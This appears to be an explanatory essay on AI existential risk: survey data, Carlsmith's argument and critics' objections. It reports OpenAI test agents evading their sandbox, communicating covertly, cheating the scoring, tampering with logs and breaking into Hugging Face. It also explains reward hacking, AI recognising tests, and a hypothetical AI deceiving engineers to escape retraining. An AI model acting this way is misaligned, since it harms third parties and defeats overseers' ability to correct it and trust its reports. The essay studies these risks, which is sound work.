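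Both surveys are old, since researchers answered them before AI agents broke into real companies in 2026. The news site Cybernews polled 103 researchers from 1 to 9 October 2026. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* ("Researchers warn about the greatest risk of AI"), 30.4 percent thought it very plausible that a self-improving AI would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and 7.8 percent thought it not at all plausible. Playtech's headline reports that almost 40 percent of researchers want to slow the development of advanced systems. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026), apparently about the same poll, reports that more than half want to slow or stop it. As in 2016, the headline depends on which answers the writer adds together. With only 103 respondents, a handful of people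 could also move either figure by several points.

### What the median conceals

The median is the middle answer when all the answers are put in order, so a median of 10 percent doesn't show whether researchers agree. The answers to AI Impacts are closer to a split than to agreement. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) notes that they ranged from 0 to 100 percent. In the latest survey, 49 percent of respondents gave less than 10 percent, while 26 percent gave at least 25 percent. The high answers pull the mean up to almost twice the median.

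The median can also exaggerate a change of opinion, because answers tend to bunch at round numbers such as 1, 5 and 10 percent. Only 51 percent of respondents gave an estimate of 10 percent or more. If two in every hundred had said 5 percent instead of 10, the median would have fallen below 10 and perhaps back to 5. So the doubling of the median since 2023 does not necessarily mean that researchers became twice as worried, and the small rise in the mean suggests that they did not.

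AI researchers are just as split over what to do. When asked which pace of development would make them most optimistic about the next five years, 34 percent chose a faster one, 34 percent a slower one and 29 percent the present one. They agreed more about research, with 72 percent wanting more work on AI safety.

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve predictions, has measured this kind of disagreement in its standing panel of experts. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) attributes about half of the variation in the forecasts to the uncertainty each expert expressed and about half to disagreement between experts. The great majority of the forecasts fell far short of what the leaders of AI companies say about imminent superintelligence. Still, the median expert thought that by 2040 AI would have an effect comparable to a "technology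 of the century". These forecasts are about the speed and effects of AI progress, so they are only indirect evidence about extinction.

*AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) is based on interviews with 25 leading researchers from universities and AI companies. They disagreed about whether AI could improve itself in a runaway process, when that might happen and how risky it would be.

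### People who do not answer

About nine in ten of the researchers whom AI Impacts approached did not reply. Roughly 760 people gave a probability of 10 percent or more. The share of all invited researchers who would have done so could therefore be anywhere from 4 percent, if none of those who did not reply would have, to 96 percent, if all of them would have. Narrowing this range takes evidence that people who reply resemble people who do not, which the response rate alone does not provide.

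Katja Grace, who leads the survey, collects evidence on whether its respondents were a biased sample in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, which deals mainly with the 2023 survey. The invitation did not mention risk and described the topic only as "the future of AI progress". AI Impacts paid respondents, typically $50, to give people without strong feelings a reason to take part. About 95 percent of those who answered any questions reached the end, so very few can have quit out of annoyance at the questions about extinction. Women and people who had studied in Asia answered less often than others. But women were only about a tenth of the researchers approached, and people who had studied in Asia gave higher estimates of the risk, so their lower response rate would have lowered the overall estimate.

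Grace's best evidence comes from respondents who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social effects of machines smarter than people. Their median was also 5 percent, so it is very unlikely that the 2023 figure arose because members of the AI safety community rushed to fill in the questionnaire.

Researchers who think such surveys are silly may ignore the invitation, and this is harder to rule out. Grace mentions an informal poll, which she calls tiny, suggesting that perhaps a tenth of those who do not answer have reasons connected with their opinions. The response rate also fell from 15 percent in 2023 to 10 percent in 2024, so part of the rise in the median could come from a change in who answered.

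A public event at Harvard shows how large the effect of self-selection can be. The organisers asked the audience a slightly altered version of the AI Impacts question before the event. The median answer was in the 40 to 60 percent range, about ten times the researchers' median in 2023. The audience had chosen to spend an evening on existential risk, but they also answered more than two years later than the researchers, so self-selection is not the only cause of the difference.

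Employees of the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented in the AI Impacts survey, because these companies now publish less at the conferences where the survey finds its respondents. These employees' views are known mostly from those who volunteer them. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* ("There is a chance of human extinction, says a former researcher at big AI laboratories") summarises interviews that the nonprofit Palisade Research published with twelve current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance of extinction at 10 percent or more, and Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at both OpenAI and DeepMind, put it at about half. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) also reports that Marcus Williams of OpenAI estimated a 70 percent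 chance within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

Palisade admits that its sample is unrepresentative. It found people through its own contacts, and those with something to say were more likely to accept. The interviews show that some well-informed insiders are very worried, but not what proportion of their colleagues agree.

### Concerned, but suspicious of exaggeration

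Field asked researchers whether they agreed with nine statements taken from common arguments about AI safety. Of the respondents, 77 percent agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, while 43 percent agreed that such risks are generally overstated. The two figures total 120 percent, so at least a fifth of respondents must have agreed with both.

That is consistent, just as a doctor can think that newspapers exaggerate the danger of a virus and still want virologists to study it. Etzioni could have used the 43 percent for a headline about sceptical experts, and Dafoe and Russell could have used the 77 percent for one about worried experts. The 77 percent is more relevant to whether the subject deserves technical attention, although "catastrophic" covers disasters much smaller than extinction.

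Field found that opinions tended to fall into two clusters. People in one regard AI as a tool. They think future systems will have no goals of their own, someone can always switch them off, and the warnings are exaggerated. People in the other regard advanced AI as an agent that will develop a drive to preserve itself. In *Method, Mind, and Morality*, Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026) found a similar range of views in 57 interviews with AI professionals, from AI as a passive tool to AI as a "digital mind".

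Field also asked how well respondents knew certain concepts, including instrumental convergence and scalable oversight. Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with very different goals have the same intermediate aims, such as staying in operation and gaining resources. Scalable oversight means methods for supervising systems more capable than their supervisors. The least concerned respondents tended to know these concepts least, and Field suggests that some scepticism may come from unfamiliarity with the research rather than disagreement with its premises.

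The abstract of the paper makes the ignorance look greater than the tables do. It says that only 21 percent of the experts "had heard of" instrumental convergence. In the results, 21 percent is the share who knew it well or knew a fair amount about it. Another table puts those who had at most heard of it at 63 percent, which means that 37 percent knew at least a little. Even that is a low figure for an idea so central to the argument, but the abstract's version is wrong. (The abstract also has 78 percent where the tables have 77, which hardly matters.)

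The paper's conclusion describes the link between unfamiliarity and low concern as strong. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking that the risks are overstated was −0.23, where 0 means no linear relationship and −1 a perfect inverse one. Squared, this means that familiarity accounts for roughly 5 percent of the variation in that opinion. With about a hundred respondents, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.4 to almost zero.

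### Which way the correlation runs

Learning the concepts may make people more worried, as Field suggests. But worried people also have more reason to read about AI safety, and people who find the first article unconvincing have little reason to read a second. Each of these would produce the same correlation between knowing the concepts and being worried. People who know the terms of astrology are also more likely to believe in it, but that doesn't show that disbelief in astrology comes from ignorance.

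Part of the correlation between familiarity and concern may come from the AI safety researchers in the sample. They made up about ten of the 111 respondents, and most came from a fellowship programme that Field was also taking part in. They knew the safety concepts well and strongly disagreed that the risks are overstated, while academics were on average close to neutral. Including them would create a correlation in the whole sample even if there were none among academics.

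Field's survey included a small test of whether reading changes minds. He randomly gave respondents a passage by Russell, a passage by one of two other writers who warn about technology, or a magazine article about AI that did not mention existential risk. Opinions shifted slightly towards concern, but too little to distinguish from chance. The result does not support Field's explanation, but it does not rule it out either, because less than five minutes of reading is a weak substitute for knowing a subject.

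Grace's result counts somewhat against the idea that unfamiliarity causes scepticism. If it did, people who had barely thought about machines smarter than humans should have given lower probabilities than the rest, but their median was the same. Of Field's respondents, 51 percent expected advanced AI to develop a drive for self-preservation, although most knew little or nothing about the term "instrumental convergence". They had apparently met the idea, or thought of it themselves, without learning its name.

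The most concerned respondents were slightly less familiar with some standard concepts of machine learning. This is weak support for a sceptic's argument that their fear comes from not knowing how the technology works, and the opposite argument is equally weak. Both groups could learn something from reading each other's work, but the survey does not show whose opinion would change.

### What they disagree about

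*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) examined why some researchers are worried and others are not, using 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman Podcast, a long-running interview series with many guests from AI. It used language models to break each guest's argument into a conclusion and its supporting premises. Two models did each task independently, and a third compared their work and made the final decision.

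They sorted the premises into five types: definitions, claims about present facts, forecasts, causal claims and value judgements. The models also filled in premises that the argument needed but the speaker had left unstated. Two people checked 200 of these chains of reasoning, and neither had any reservation about 196.

The guests reached 209 conclusions about existential risk, of which 87 were optimistic, 106 pessimistic and 16 neutral. Pairing each optimistic conclusion with each pessimistic one from a different person gave 9,182 pairs. In 7,526 of them, or 82 percent, the two conclusions contradicted each other. The figure was 37 percent for AI's effect on jobs and 26 percent for its effect on human relationships. Optimists and pessimists about extinction are thus mostly talking about the same thing, which is less true of people who argue about AI companions.

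Koçak and colleagues then asked which premises caused the conflict. They focused on root disagreements, which would remain even if the two sides settled everything else.

| Type of premise | Share of root disagreements about existential risk | Share expected if people disagreed evenly about everything they mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| Causes | 40.1% | 28.6% |
| Forecasts | 25.7% | 10.7% |
| Present facts | 19.0% | 38.6% |
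| Values | 11.1% | 16.6% |

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, puts the risk of extinction by AI at less than 1 percent, while Yampolskiy puts it at 99 percent. Both regard extinction as unacceptable, and they broadly agree on what present systems can do. LeCun expects capabilities to grow gradually, giving people time to develop countermeasures, as they did with spam filters. Yampolskiy thinks that controlling a superintelligence forever would require extremely complex software that never has a bug. They disagree about whether progress will be slow enough for safety work to keep up and whether people could recover from a failure.

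Fridman chose the podcast guests, who are not a sample of AI researchers. Guests who appear often or argue at length contribute more conclusions than others. The 82 percent therefore describes pairs of conclusions, not the share of experts who disagree. The classification also depends on language models, which may miss a conflict of values that neither speaker states. The models had to supply 42.5 percent of the value judgements in the whole collection.

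Adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to identify exactly where their views differ, is a slower method that has produced a similar result. The Forecasting Research Institute organised one between people worried about AI and people sceptical of the danger. Participants can question each other about unstated values, which is impossible with a transcript. Koçak and colleagues describe an effort of this kind in which small groups of experts spent months in structured discussion. The discussions showed that the experts disagreed mainly in their forecasts and their beliefs about how AI would develop, not in their moral views, but their positions hardly converged.

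The experts argued for months without converging, but they disagreed about causes and forecasts. These are more open to research than a dispute over whether human extinction would be bad, which no experiment could help resolve. Forecasts can be checked when their date arrives, and LeCun's expectation of gradual progress, for example, makes some observations over the next few years more likely than others. The claim that nobody could recover from a superintelligence escaping control is much harder to test in advance, and waiting for an escape to test it would defeat the purpose.

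### What expert opinion can settle

Etzioni's claim that only a fringe of AI scientists worried about superintelligence is no longer tenable. In the survey, about 760 people who had published at leading AI conferences and journals gave at least a 10 percent chance to extinction or something comparable, and that figure includes only those who answered. Grace sees documenting this concern as a main use of the survey, because the public could otherwise have been reassured by believing that nobody working in AI was worried.

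The surveys cannot establish the probability of extinction. Averaging guesses works well when people can see what they are estimating and their mistakes tend to cancel out. No researcher has seen a superintelligence, and many have read the same few books and articles, so a mistake in those texts would push many answers in the same direction. Grace herself calls the results "rough estimates" and would rather people investigate the danger more thoroughly than act on the exact numbers.

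*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* describes an experiment that put the AI Impacts question to 241 models from 33 developers. The typical answer was 10%. This agreement adds little evidence and should not be treated as agreement among 241 more experts, because the models learned from largely the same text, some of which probably contained the survey results.

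## The argument for taking the danger seriously, premise by premise

A survey can show how many researchers fear extinction, but their estimates are only as good as the reasons behind them. Most people who expect AI to escape human control rely on some version of this argument:

1. People can build AI that exceeds them in the abilities that bring power, such as science, strategy, hacking and persuasion.
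2. There are strong incentives to make such AI act as an agent, which plans and takes actions in pursuit of a goal.
3. Nobody can yet reliably set the goals of such a system or check what they are.
4. A system with the wrong goals would have reason to resist correction.
5. It could succeed.
6. The loss to humanity would be permanent.

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2022) assigns a probability to each premise of a similar argument, so readers can say exactly where they disagree. Joseph Carlsmith wrote the report at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, and first released it in 2021. He estimates the probability of an existential catastrophe by 2070. This includes outcomes in which people survive but permanently lose control, so his total is not the probability that everyone dies.

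### The abilities that matter

In Carlsmith's argument, a dangerous AI needs to outperform the best humans only at some tasks that bring real power, such as hacking. It must also be able to plan, and to understand what having power over people would allow it to do. He gave a 65 percent chance that such systems would be possible and affordable by 2070.

The best-known measure of progress comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and estimates the length of task, in human working time, that each model can complete half the time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives about three and a half minutes for GPT-4, released in 2023, and a little over five hours for Claude Opus 4.5, released in 2025. A correction in March 2026 lowered the figures for recent models by up to a fifth, which hardly affects the trend. In May,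 METR added an estimate of at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview.

METR calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its present tasks, so nobody knows how long a task the newest models can complete. A model that completes a task only half the time is less reliable than most employers would accept from a person. Software also suits AI unusually well, because an AI can often test its code within seconds. Running a laboratory or negotiating with a government provides slower and vaguer feedback.

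Hacking is easier to test than strategy or persuasion. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that by July 2026 the company's models had found a correct answer at least once to 700 of the 898 tasks in ExploitGym, a difficult test of hacking skill. That count is generous, because a single success by any model is enough and agents could obtain some answers by cheating.

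These results show rapid progress in a few of the abilities on Carlsmith's list, but they do not show that any system could overpower humanity. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) notes that the International AI Safety Report of 2026 concluded that today's systems cannot cause people to lose control. Progress may also stall. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy record several researchers who saw no clear path from current methods to AGI, though that view was easier to hold in 2023, when their survey appeared and the best models could manage only tasks that take people minutes.

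### Tools and agents

A common objection is that AI is a tool and tools have no goals. A hammer doesn't object when someone puts it down.

Carlsmith uses "agentic planning" to mean making and carrying out plans, in pursuit of objectives, based on a model of the world, so the argument does not require AI to have desires or feelings. A chess program already does something like this kind of planning on a board. Companies now train language models to do it with computers, because customers will pay more for a program that repairs a fault than for one that explains how to repair it.

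Carlsmith gave an 80 percent chance that, if such systems were feasible, there would be strong incentives to build them. He thought many tasks would need planning and that some systems might develop the ability to plan even if nobody had asked for it. He counted the second case as an incentive too, in the same way that there is an incentive to make flammable tables if people will buy tables and flammable ones are the only kind anyone can make. He left 20 percent for the possibility that collections of narrow, specialised programs would do most of the work.

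By 2026 several companies were selling AI agents, so the incentive to build agents of some kind was no longer in doubt. It is less clear that anyone needs the dangerous kind. If Newport is right that companies could stop building such agents with almost no loss of revenue, the commercial incentive is weaker than Carlsmith supposed. An agent that works on a customer's problem for six hours and then stops is also very different from one that pursues a goal for years.

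### Setting a goal and checking it

Developers train modern AI systems by rewarding behaviour that scores well, rather than by writing a goal into them. The training process adjusts the system until it gets higher scores, but the behaviour developers can score often differs slightly from the behaviour they want. OpenAI describes a program from about a decade ago that was learning to play a boat-racing game and kept collecting the same targets for points instead of finishing the race. Researchers call this reward hacking. Swoboda and colleagues compare the wider problem to King Midas, who asked for everything he touched to turn to gold and then found that his food did too.

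Checking a goal is hard for a different reason. Carlsmith calls a system fully aligned if it would behave as its designers intended in any physically possible situation, and practically aligned if it does so in every situation it will meet. A test can cover only a sample of situations. If a system can also tell a test from ordinary use, even a long record of good results may be weak evidence of how it will behave elsewhere. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) lists this ability to recognize tests among the preconditions of the danger.

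Carlsmith was most unsure about this part of the argument. He gave only a 40 percent chance that a system that behaved well in use would be much harder to build than one that behaved badly but still looked attractive to deploy. Full alignment seemed very difficult to him, but he thought that strong training against any visible attempt to gain power might help a lot if people kept control over what the system could do and where they used it.

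### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. It ran them with weaker safeguards than it uses on its products, to see what they were capable of. The main model, a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, ran as many separate agents, each meant to work alone and without internet access. Agents that were stuck on their tasks found ways to leave messages for one another and to get online. They then broke into parts of OpenAI's own research network and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, from which they obtained a limited amount of private data. OpenAI says that its customers' data was not affected.

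Three outside investigators, Wijk and Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, then spent a total of six days at OpenAI. They published their account in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Greenblatt (2026), in a summary with the same title, says that about 1,200 agents used the message board between 7 and 13 July. Within four hours they had a method of cheating that worked on every task in the test. They then spent days trying to trick the scoring program into accepting the cheated answers, and tried to tamper with its logs. The investigators found that about 700 of the agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

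Early reports gave a simpler motive. In July, Fortune (2026) wrote that the agents had been searching Hugging Face's datasets for answers, and quoted Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". By August it was clear that most of the agents already had the correct answers. They had read about the test online and reasoned that the scoring program would also check whether they had solved each task in the intended way. OpenAI's version did not check this, so the hacking did not improve their scores.

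OpenAI blames four patterns of behaviour: reward hacking, persistence on tasks that seemed impossible, unauthorised communication, and the adoption of goals from other agents. Of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, 93 percent came from the 198 that no OpenAI model had ever answered correctly. OpenAI also reviewed one of the training runs that had produced the research model, using monitoring it had improved with hindsight. It found that agents had probed the limits of their test environments and shared information with one another more often as the run went on, and that training had then reinforced some of the probing.

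This is good evidence that developers cannot yet reliably set or check the goals of their systems. OpenAI wanted to know how well its models could solve hacking problems, but its agents attacked another company to satisfy a check that did not exist. The break-ins by Anthropic's models and the company's warning to investors about concealed objectives suggest that the problem is not limited to OpenAI.

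Fortune (2026) reported in August that OpenAI had asked the independent investigators to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, although the first agents had begun leaving messages in May. The explanation of how training encouraged the behaviour therefore comes mostly from OpenAI. According to The Decoder, METR wants investigators of future incidents to trace misbehaviour to particular training runs and to ask whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

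OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot", and in Planned Obsolescence Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, writes that in her personal view it was a major one and might be the last. It was still very far from extinction. The agents were taking a hacking test with reduced safeguards, and they were trying to get a better score. They were also badly organised. One posted on the message board that others were blocking its work and ignoring its requests to pause. Getting from this incident to a threat to humanity means assuming much more capable systems, goals that reach well beyond a test, and developers who fail to fix faults they now know about.

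### Human data and human values

Language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing, including most of what people have said about right and wrong. Some critics conclude that an AI trained on this writing will share human values. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell reaches a similar conclusion without mentioning training data. In an interview quoted by Swoboda and colleagues, she said she did not believe that a superintelligent system would fail to care about values such as not killing people.

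A model trained on human writing learns about human values, but a system can know a rule without following it. During the attack on Hugging Face, one agent wrote that its actions were "arguably unauthorized" and carried on because it still needed a solution. Carlsmith makes the same point with a machine built to lose at chess. Making the machine more intelligent will not lead it to discover that it ought to win.

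The objection still deserves some weight. Another agent stopped because it recognised that its next step would be unauthorised, and at least one refused to take part in what it described as malicious activity. A system with no trace of human values would be unlikely to have done either. But the agent that stopped soon received a message from another agent telling it to go ahead within six minutes, and OpenAI found that agents did not consistently distrust goals they received from each other. Values that yield to so little pressure don't offer much protection, though better training may strengthen them.

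### Why a wrong goal would lead to resistance

Instrumental convergence is the idea that agents with very different goals would share some intermediate aims. Nick Bostrom, building on earlier work by the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, lists five: staying in operation, keeping one's goals unchanged, becoming more capable, developing technology, and acquiring resources. Each is useful for almost any other goal an agent might have.

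Suppose an AI runs an electrical grid (an example adapted from Carlsmith). Its designers want it to supply towns A and B, but training has given it the goal of always supplying A first. Engineers notice that B keeps losing power and plan to retrain the system in three days.

The system compares two plans. If it does nothing, A keeps its priority for three more days. It could instead send the engineers false readings so that they cancel the retraining. If this works, A keeps its priority for 1,000 days. If the engineers see through it, they switch the system off at once and A gets nothing. When the chance of success is p, the expected number of days is 1,000 × p. The deception is therefore the better plan whenever

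1,000 × p > 3,

that is, whenever it has more than a 0.3 percent chance of working.

The result of this calculation would be the same if the goal were to favour B, or to make electricity as cheap as possible, so long as retraining would remove that goal. The calculation involves no hatred of the engineers or fear of death.

The result depends on how far ahead the goal extends. If the goal concerned only the next seven days, deception could gain at most seven days of priority instead of three, and it would need a better than 43 percent chance of success to be worth trying. The argument would also fail if the goal counted heavily against deception, or if training had produced a system that never considered such plans. Carlsmith therefore treats instrumental convergence as a claim about how real systems will tend to behave, which evidence could refute. He doubts that training can easily manage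 the "delicate dance" of producing a system that understands how useful power would be but ignores this whenever it makes a plan.

The psychologist Steven Pinker objects that intelligence does not make people into conquerors, and jokingly offers women as a counterexample. Carlsmith replies that people mostly refrain from seeking power because it is difficult, risky or wrong. Few people try to build a billion-dollar company, for example, but most would cross the street to pick up a cheque for a billion dollars. A much more capable system might often find power that easy to gain. But if these are the reasons people refrain, laws, supervision and moral training could restrain AI too, and Carlsmith accepts that this may point to ways of controlling it.

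Another objection is that people seek power because doing so helped their ancestors survive and reproduce, and AI has no such history. But the grid's calculation involves only a goal and a plan, with no evolved drives. In an OpenAI experiment that Carlsmith describes, two teams of simple AI players learned hide-and-seek in a simulated room. The hiders earned rewards only for staying out of sight, and the seekers only for spotting them. Both teams learned to take control of the blocks and ramps, and the hiders locked the ramps away before the seekers could reach them. This shows that training can produce resource-gathering that nobody directly rewarded. The designers had probably built the room to see whether the players would learn to use tools, so the experiment shows little about how often this would happen elsewhere.

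The Hugging Face incident is an example outside a game. Some agents stopped working on their own tasks and began collecting passwords and access that might be useful to the group. This fits the thesis well, but the incident is weaker evidence that AI will resist correction. In early July OpenAI rebuilt the affected system, which wiped the message board, and within days agents had made a new one. OpenAI attributes this to agents that were stuck and needed help, which is different from trying to avoid shutdown.

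### Switching it off

In 2016 Eric Schmidt, who had led Google for a decade, was asked about AI causing human extinction. He replied, "Don't you think humans would notice this happening?" and added that they would surely then turn the computers off. Swoboda and colleagues treat this as part of a broader argument that humanity would pass several checkpoints on the way to disaster and could stop at any of them. Pinker suggests stopping before the start, by not building a doomsday computer if one would be dangerous.

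Pinker's advice is sound, but Yudkowsky and Soares give the same advice because they think the danger is real. The question is whether everyone will follow it when they have incentives not to.

Schmidt's reply depends on people noticing in time, and OpenAI did not. One of its teams saw agents using the message board and the internet in late May. The people who dealt with the outage in early July did not realise what this meant, and testing resumed. A security alert led to an investigation on 19 July, almost eight weeks after the first sighting and three days after Hugging Face had announced the break-in. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several such signs or failed to act on them. OpenAI stopped the tests once it understood what was happening, and nothing in its account suggests that the agents could have prevented this,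 but most of the damage had already been done.

A more capable system might also show fewer signs of danger. The grid in the example has reason to deceive its engineers only if deception is likely enough to work. Until then its best plan is to behave well, so the engineers could not tell from its behaviour whether it was safe or waiting. This is only a possibility, but it means good behaviour by a very capable system would be weaker evidence of safety than good behaviour by a simple one.

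The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah gives a more hopeful version of Schmidt's argument. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy report that he expects AI systems to fail in small ways before they fail in ways that could cause extinction, and people to learn from the small failures. In 2019 he put the chance that things would go well by default at about 90 percent. Carlsmith also expects such warnings. He points out that accidents turned several countries against nuclear power and that people have largely avoided cloning humans, though they could have tried. But he thinks people may learn too slowly if AI speeds up AI research. Companies may also refuse to adopt a safer method if it makes their systems more expensive or less capable than their rivals'.

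OpenAI's response in 2026 offers some support for both men. The company isolated the model, delayed its largest training runs and increased its monitoring. But it warned that models from other developers, including ones that anybody can download, would soon have comparable abilities, and OpenAI cannot correct those models.

### Misuse and human frailty

Others accept that AI could be catastrophic but think the real danger is people. Swoboda and colleagues set this out as the Argument from Human Frailty. AI could threaten humanity's existence only through human failings, such as carelessness, greed or malice, so reducing those failings would reduce the risk. There are good reasons to reduce them anyway, so there is little need to spend much on research into superintelligence and AI takeover.

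Much of this is true of the Hugging Face incident. People chose to weaken the safeguards and overlooked the warnings, and better security would probably have prevented the break-in. People might also deliberately use AI to do harm. In 2022, researchers showed that a system for designing medicines could just as easily propose thousands of toxic chemicals.

Swoboda and colleagues argue that the conclusion does not follow. If every accident with AI counts as a human failing because somebody built the system, the claim that only human failings make AI dangerous is true by definition and is no help in deciding what to do. If only some failings count, finding out which ones matter takes research into how advanced systems go wrong. Without such research, for example, OpenAI could not have known that training agents to work in teams might teach other agents to communicate without permission. The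 argument also depends on people being able to overcome their failings well enough, and with a superintelligence they might get only one attempt.

Misuse is better understood as a separate route to disaster. Carlsmith left it out of his calculation, so anyone who worries about it should put the total risk higher than he did.

### Whether it could succeed, and whether the loss would last

An AI that resisted correction might still fail, and many critics think that intelligence alone would not give it nearly enough power to defeat humanity. Carlsmith gave the premise that humanity would be defeated a 40 percent probability, assuming AI systems had already done more than a trillion dollars' worth of damage. He thought people might well contain even failures on that scale.

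Carlsmith was much more confident, at 95 percent, that the permanent loss of human control would be an existential catastrophe. One reason to doubt this is that sufficiently intelligent beings might all come to value the same good things, so that AI would make good use of the future it had taken. He thinks it is a mistake to expect this merely because some goals are objectively right. He objects to people losing control by accident, before they understand what they are giving up, but he does not insist that people always rule over AI. Some systems might deserve moral consideration, and sharing power with them could turn out to be the right choice.

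### Carlsmith's multiplication

Carlsmith estimates the probability of each premise assuming that the earlier ones are true, so multiplying the six probabilities gives the chance that all six premises are true. His premises are a little more specific than the six listed at the start.

| By 2070 | Carlsmith's probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| It is possible and affordable to build AI that is highly capable, plans, and understands power | 65% | 65% |
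| There are strong incentives to build it | 80% | 52% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems in use seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The result is about 5 percent. It is very sensitive to the two premises that he put at 40 percent, which concern how hard it is to build safe systems and whether unsafe ones could overpower humanity. If both rise to 80 percent, the total becomes 21 percent. If both fall to 10 percent, it becomes 0.3 percent. Two people who agree on the other four premises could therefore reach totals that differ by a factor of 64.

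Carlsmith knew that his estimate was unstable. When he tried low and high values for the premises, the result ranged from about 1 to 40 percent, and he admitted that his central estimate moved between 1 and 10 percent depending partly on his mood. As a check, he compressed the argument into three premises with probabilities of 65, 35 and 20 percent, which again gave about 5 percent, though he was already used to thinking in terms of the longer version. He also noted that most of the people he discussed the subject with were friends and colleagues who shared his concern, and that detailed pictures of the future are usually wrong.

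In May 2022 he added a note that his estimate had risen to more than 10 percent, without giving new figures for the separate premises. A single change could account for the increase, since raising either of the 40 percent figures to 80 percent doubles the total. He has since joined Anthropic, and when he announced the move he still put the chance that such technology would destroy humanity's future in double digits.

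In 2023 a group of superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting near-term events, judged the same premises. They gave higher probabilities than Carlsmith to the feasibility of such systems (80 percent), the incentives to build them (90 percent) and the difficulty of making them safe (58 percent). But they gave only 25 percent to trillion-dollar damage, 5 percent to the loss of human power and 40 percent to this being a catastrophe. Their overall estimate was 1 percent, but multiplying their six figures gives only 0.2 percent, which is another reason to put less weight on the exact numbers than on the pattern. The forecasters were more willing than Carlsmith to believe that people would build AI that was hard to make safe, but much less willing to believe that it could defeat humans.

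### A small but real chance

Most people who want the danger studied need far less certainty about the premises than Yudkowsky and Soares do. Someone could accept Carlsmith's figures for the feasibility of the systems, the incentives to build them and the badness of losing control, but give only a one-in-five chance to each of the other three premises: that safe systems are much harder to build, that unsafe ones would do enormous damage, and that the damage would grow into a loss of human control. Multiplying the six probabilities would still give 0.4 percent, or one in 250.

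Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, arrived at the same figure for existential risk from power-seeking AI by 2070. According to *How likely is extinction from superintelligent AI?*, he nevertheless thinks major efforts to understand and reduce the risk are justified. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median superforecaster gave AI a 0.4 percent chance of causing human extinction, and the median expert gave 3 percent.

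A chance of one in 250 is large enough to matter even without multiplying it by an astronomical loss. If an engineer gave those odds that an occupied block of flats would collapse, the owner would pay for an inspection, which is much cheaper than evacuating the building, and nobody would accuse the engineer of predicting a collapse. Similarly, one chance in 250 may justify funding research on how to detect concealed goals in AI without justifying a ban on advanced AI, which would need a higher probability or a much fuller account of the ban's drawbacks.

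## The objection that intelligence does not bring that much power

Many critics share the superforecasters' doubt that unsafe AI could take power from nearly everyone. They may grant that a machine could become much more intelligent than any person and have harmful goals, but deny that its intelligence would let it kill eight billion people.

People who make this objection argue that an intelligent machine would still lack knowledge that only experiments supply, and that it would have to make physical things, which is slow and often fails. They also argue that institutions would have to give it a role before it could run anything important, and that AI would improve gradually enough for people to build defences and step in. Each of these obstacles might make extinction less likely or only postpone it, depending on whether a machine could overcome the obstacle given more time.

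### Skills and experiments

Steven Pinker expressed scepticism about such scenarios in his book *Enlightenment Now* (2018). His argument about power has three steps:

1. An intelligent system is a mechanism that solves some problems well and others badly, so intelligence is not a single quantity that can grow from animals to people to machines and on to omniscience.
2. Any such system also needs knowledge of the world, which it can get only by observing and experimenting.
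3. An AI that keeps improving therefore need not become able to do whatever it wants.

On 20 September 2026 Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes the blog *Astral Codex Ten* and co-wrote *AI 2027*, challenged Pinker to a public debate in a post on X. "I think you've done enough calling us paranoid and preposterous," he wrote. He accused Pinker of spreading debunking arguments, such as the suggestion that people fear AI because they are male.

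Six days later, in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, Pinker (2026) declined to debate, saying that formal debates are a spectator sport and reward clever put-downs. He denied having insulted Alexander but stood by his view that most scenarios of doom are preposterous. His first example was the paperclip maximiser, an imagined AI that sets out to make paperclips and uses human bodies as raw material. That scenario is easy to dismiss, but someone who finds it absurd still has to explain what would prevent a more plausible one.

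Pinker also admitted that he had underestimated how capable language models would become and had not expected AI companies to release products so recklessly, according to IT之家's *哈佛大学心理学家：渲染“AI 末日”无助于应对风险，应审慎开展安全工程* ("Harvard psychologist: playing up 'AI doom' does not help with the risks, which call for careful safety engineering").

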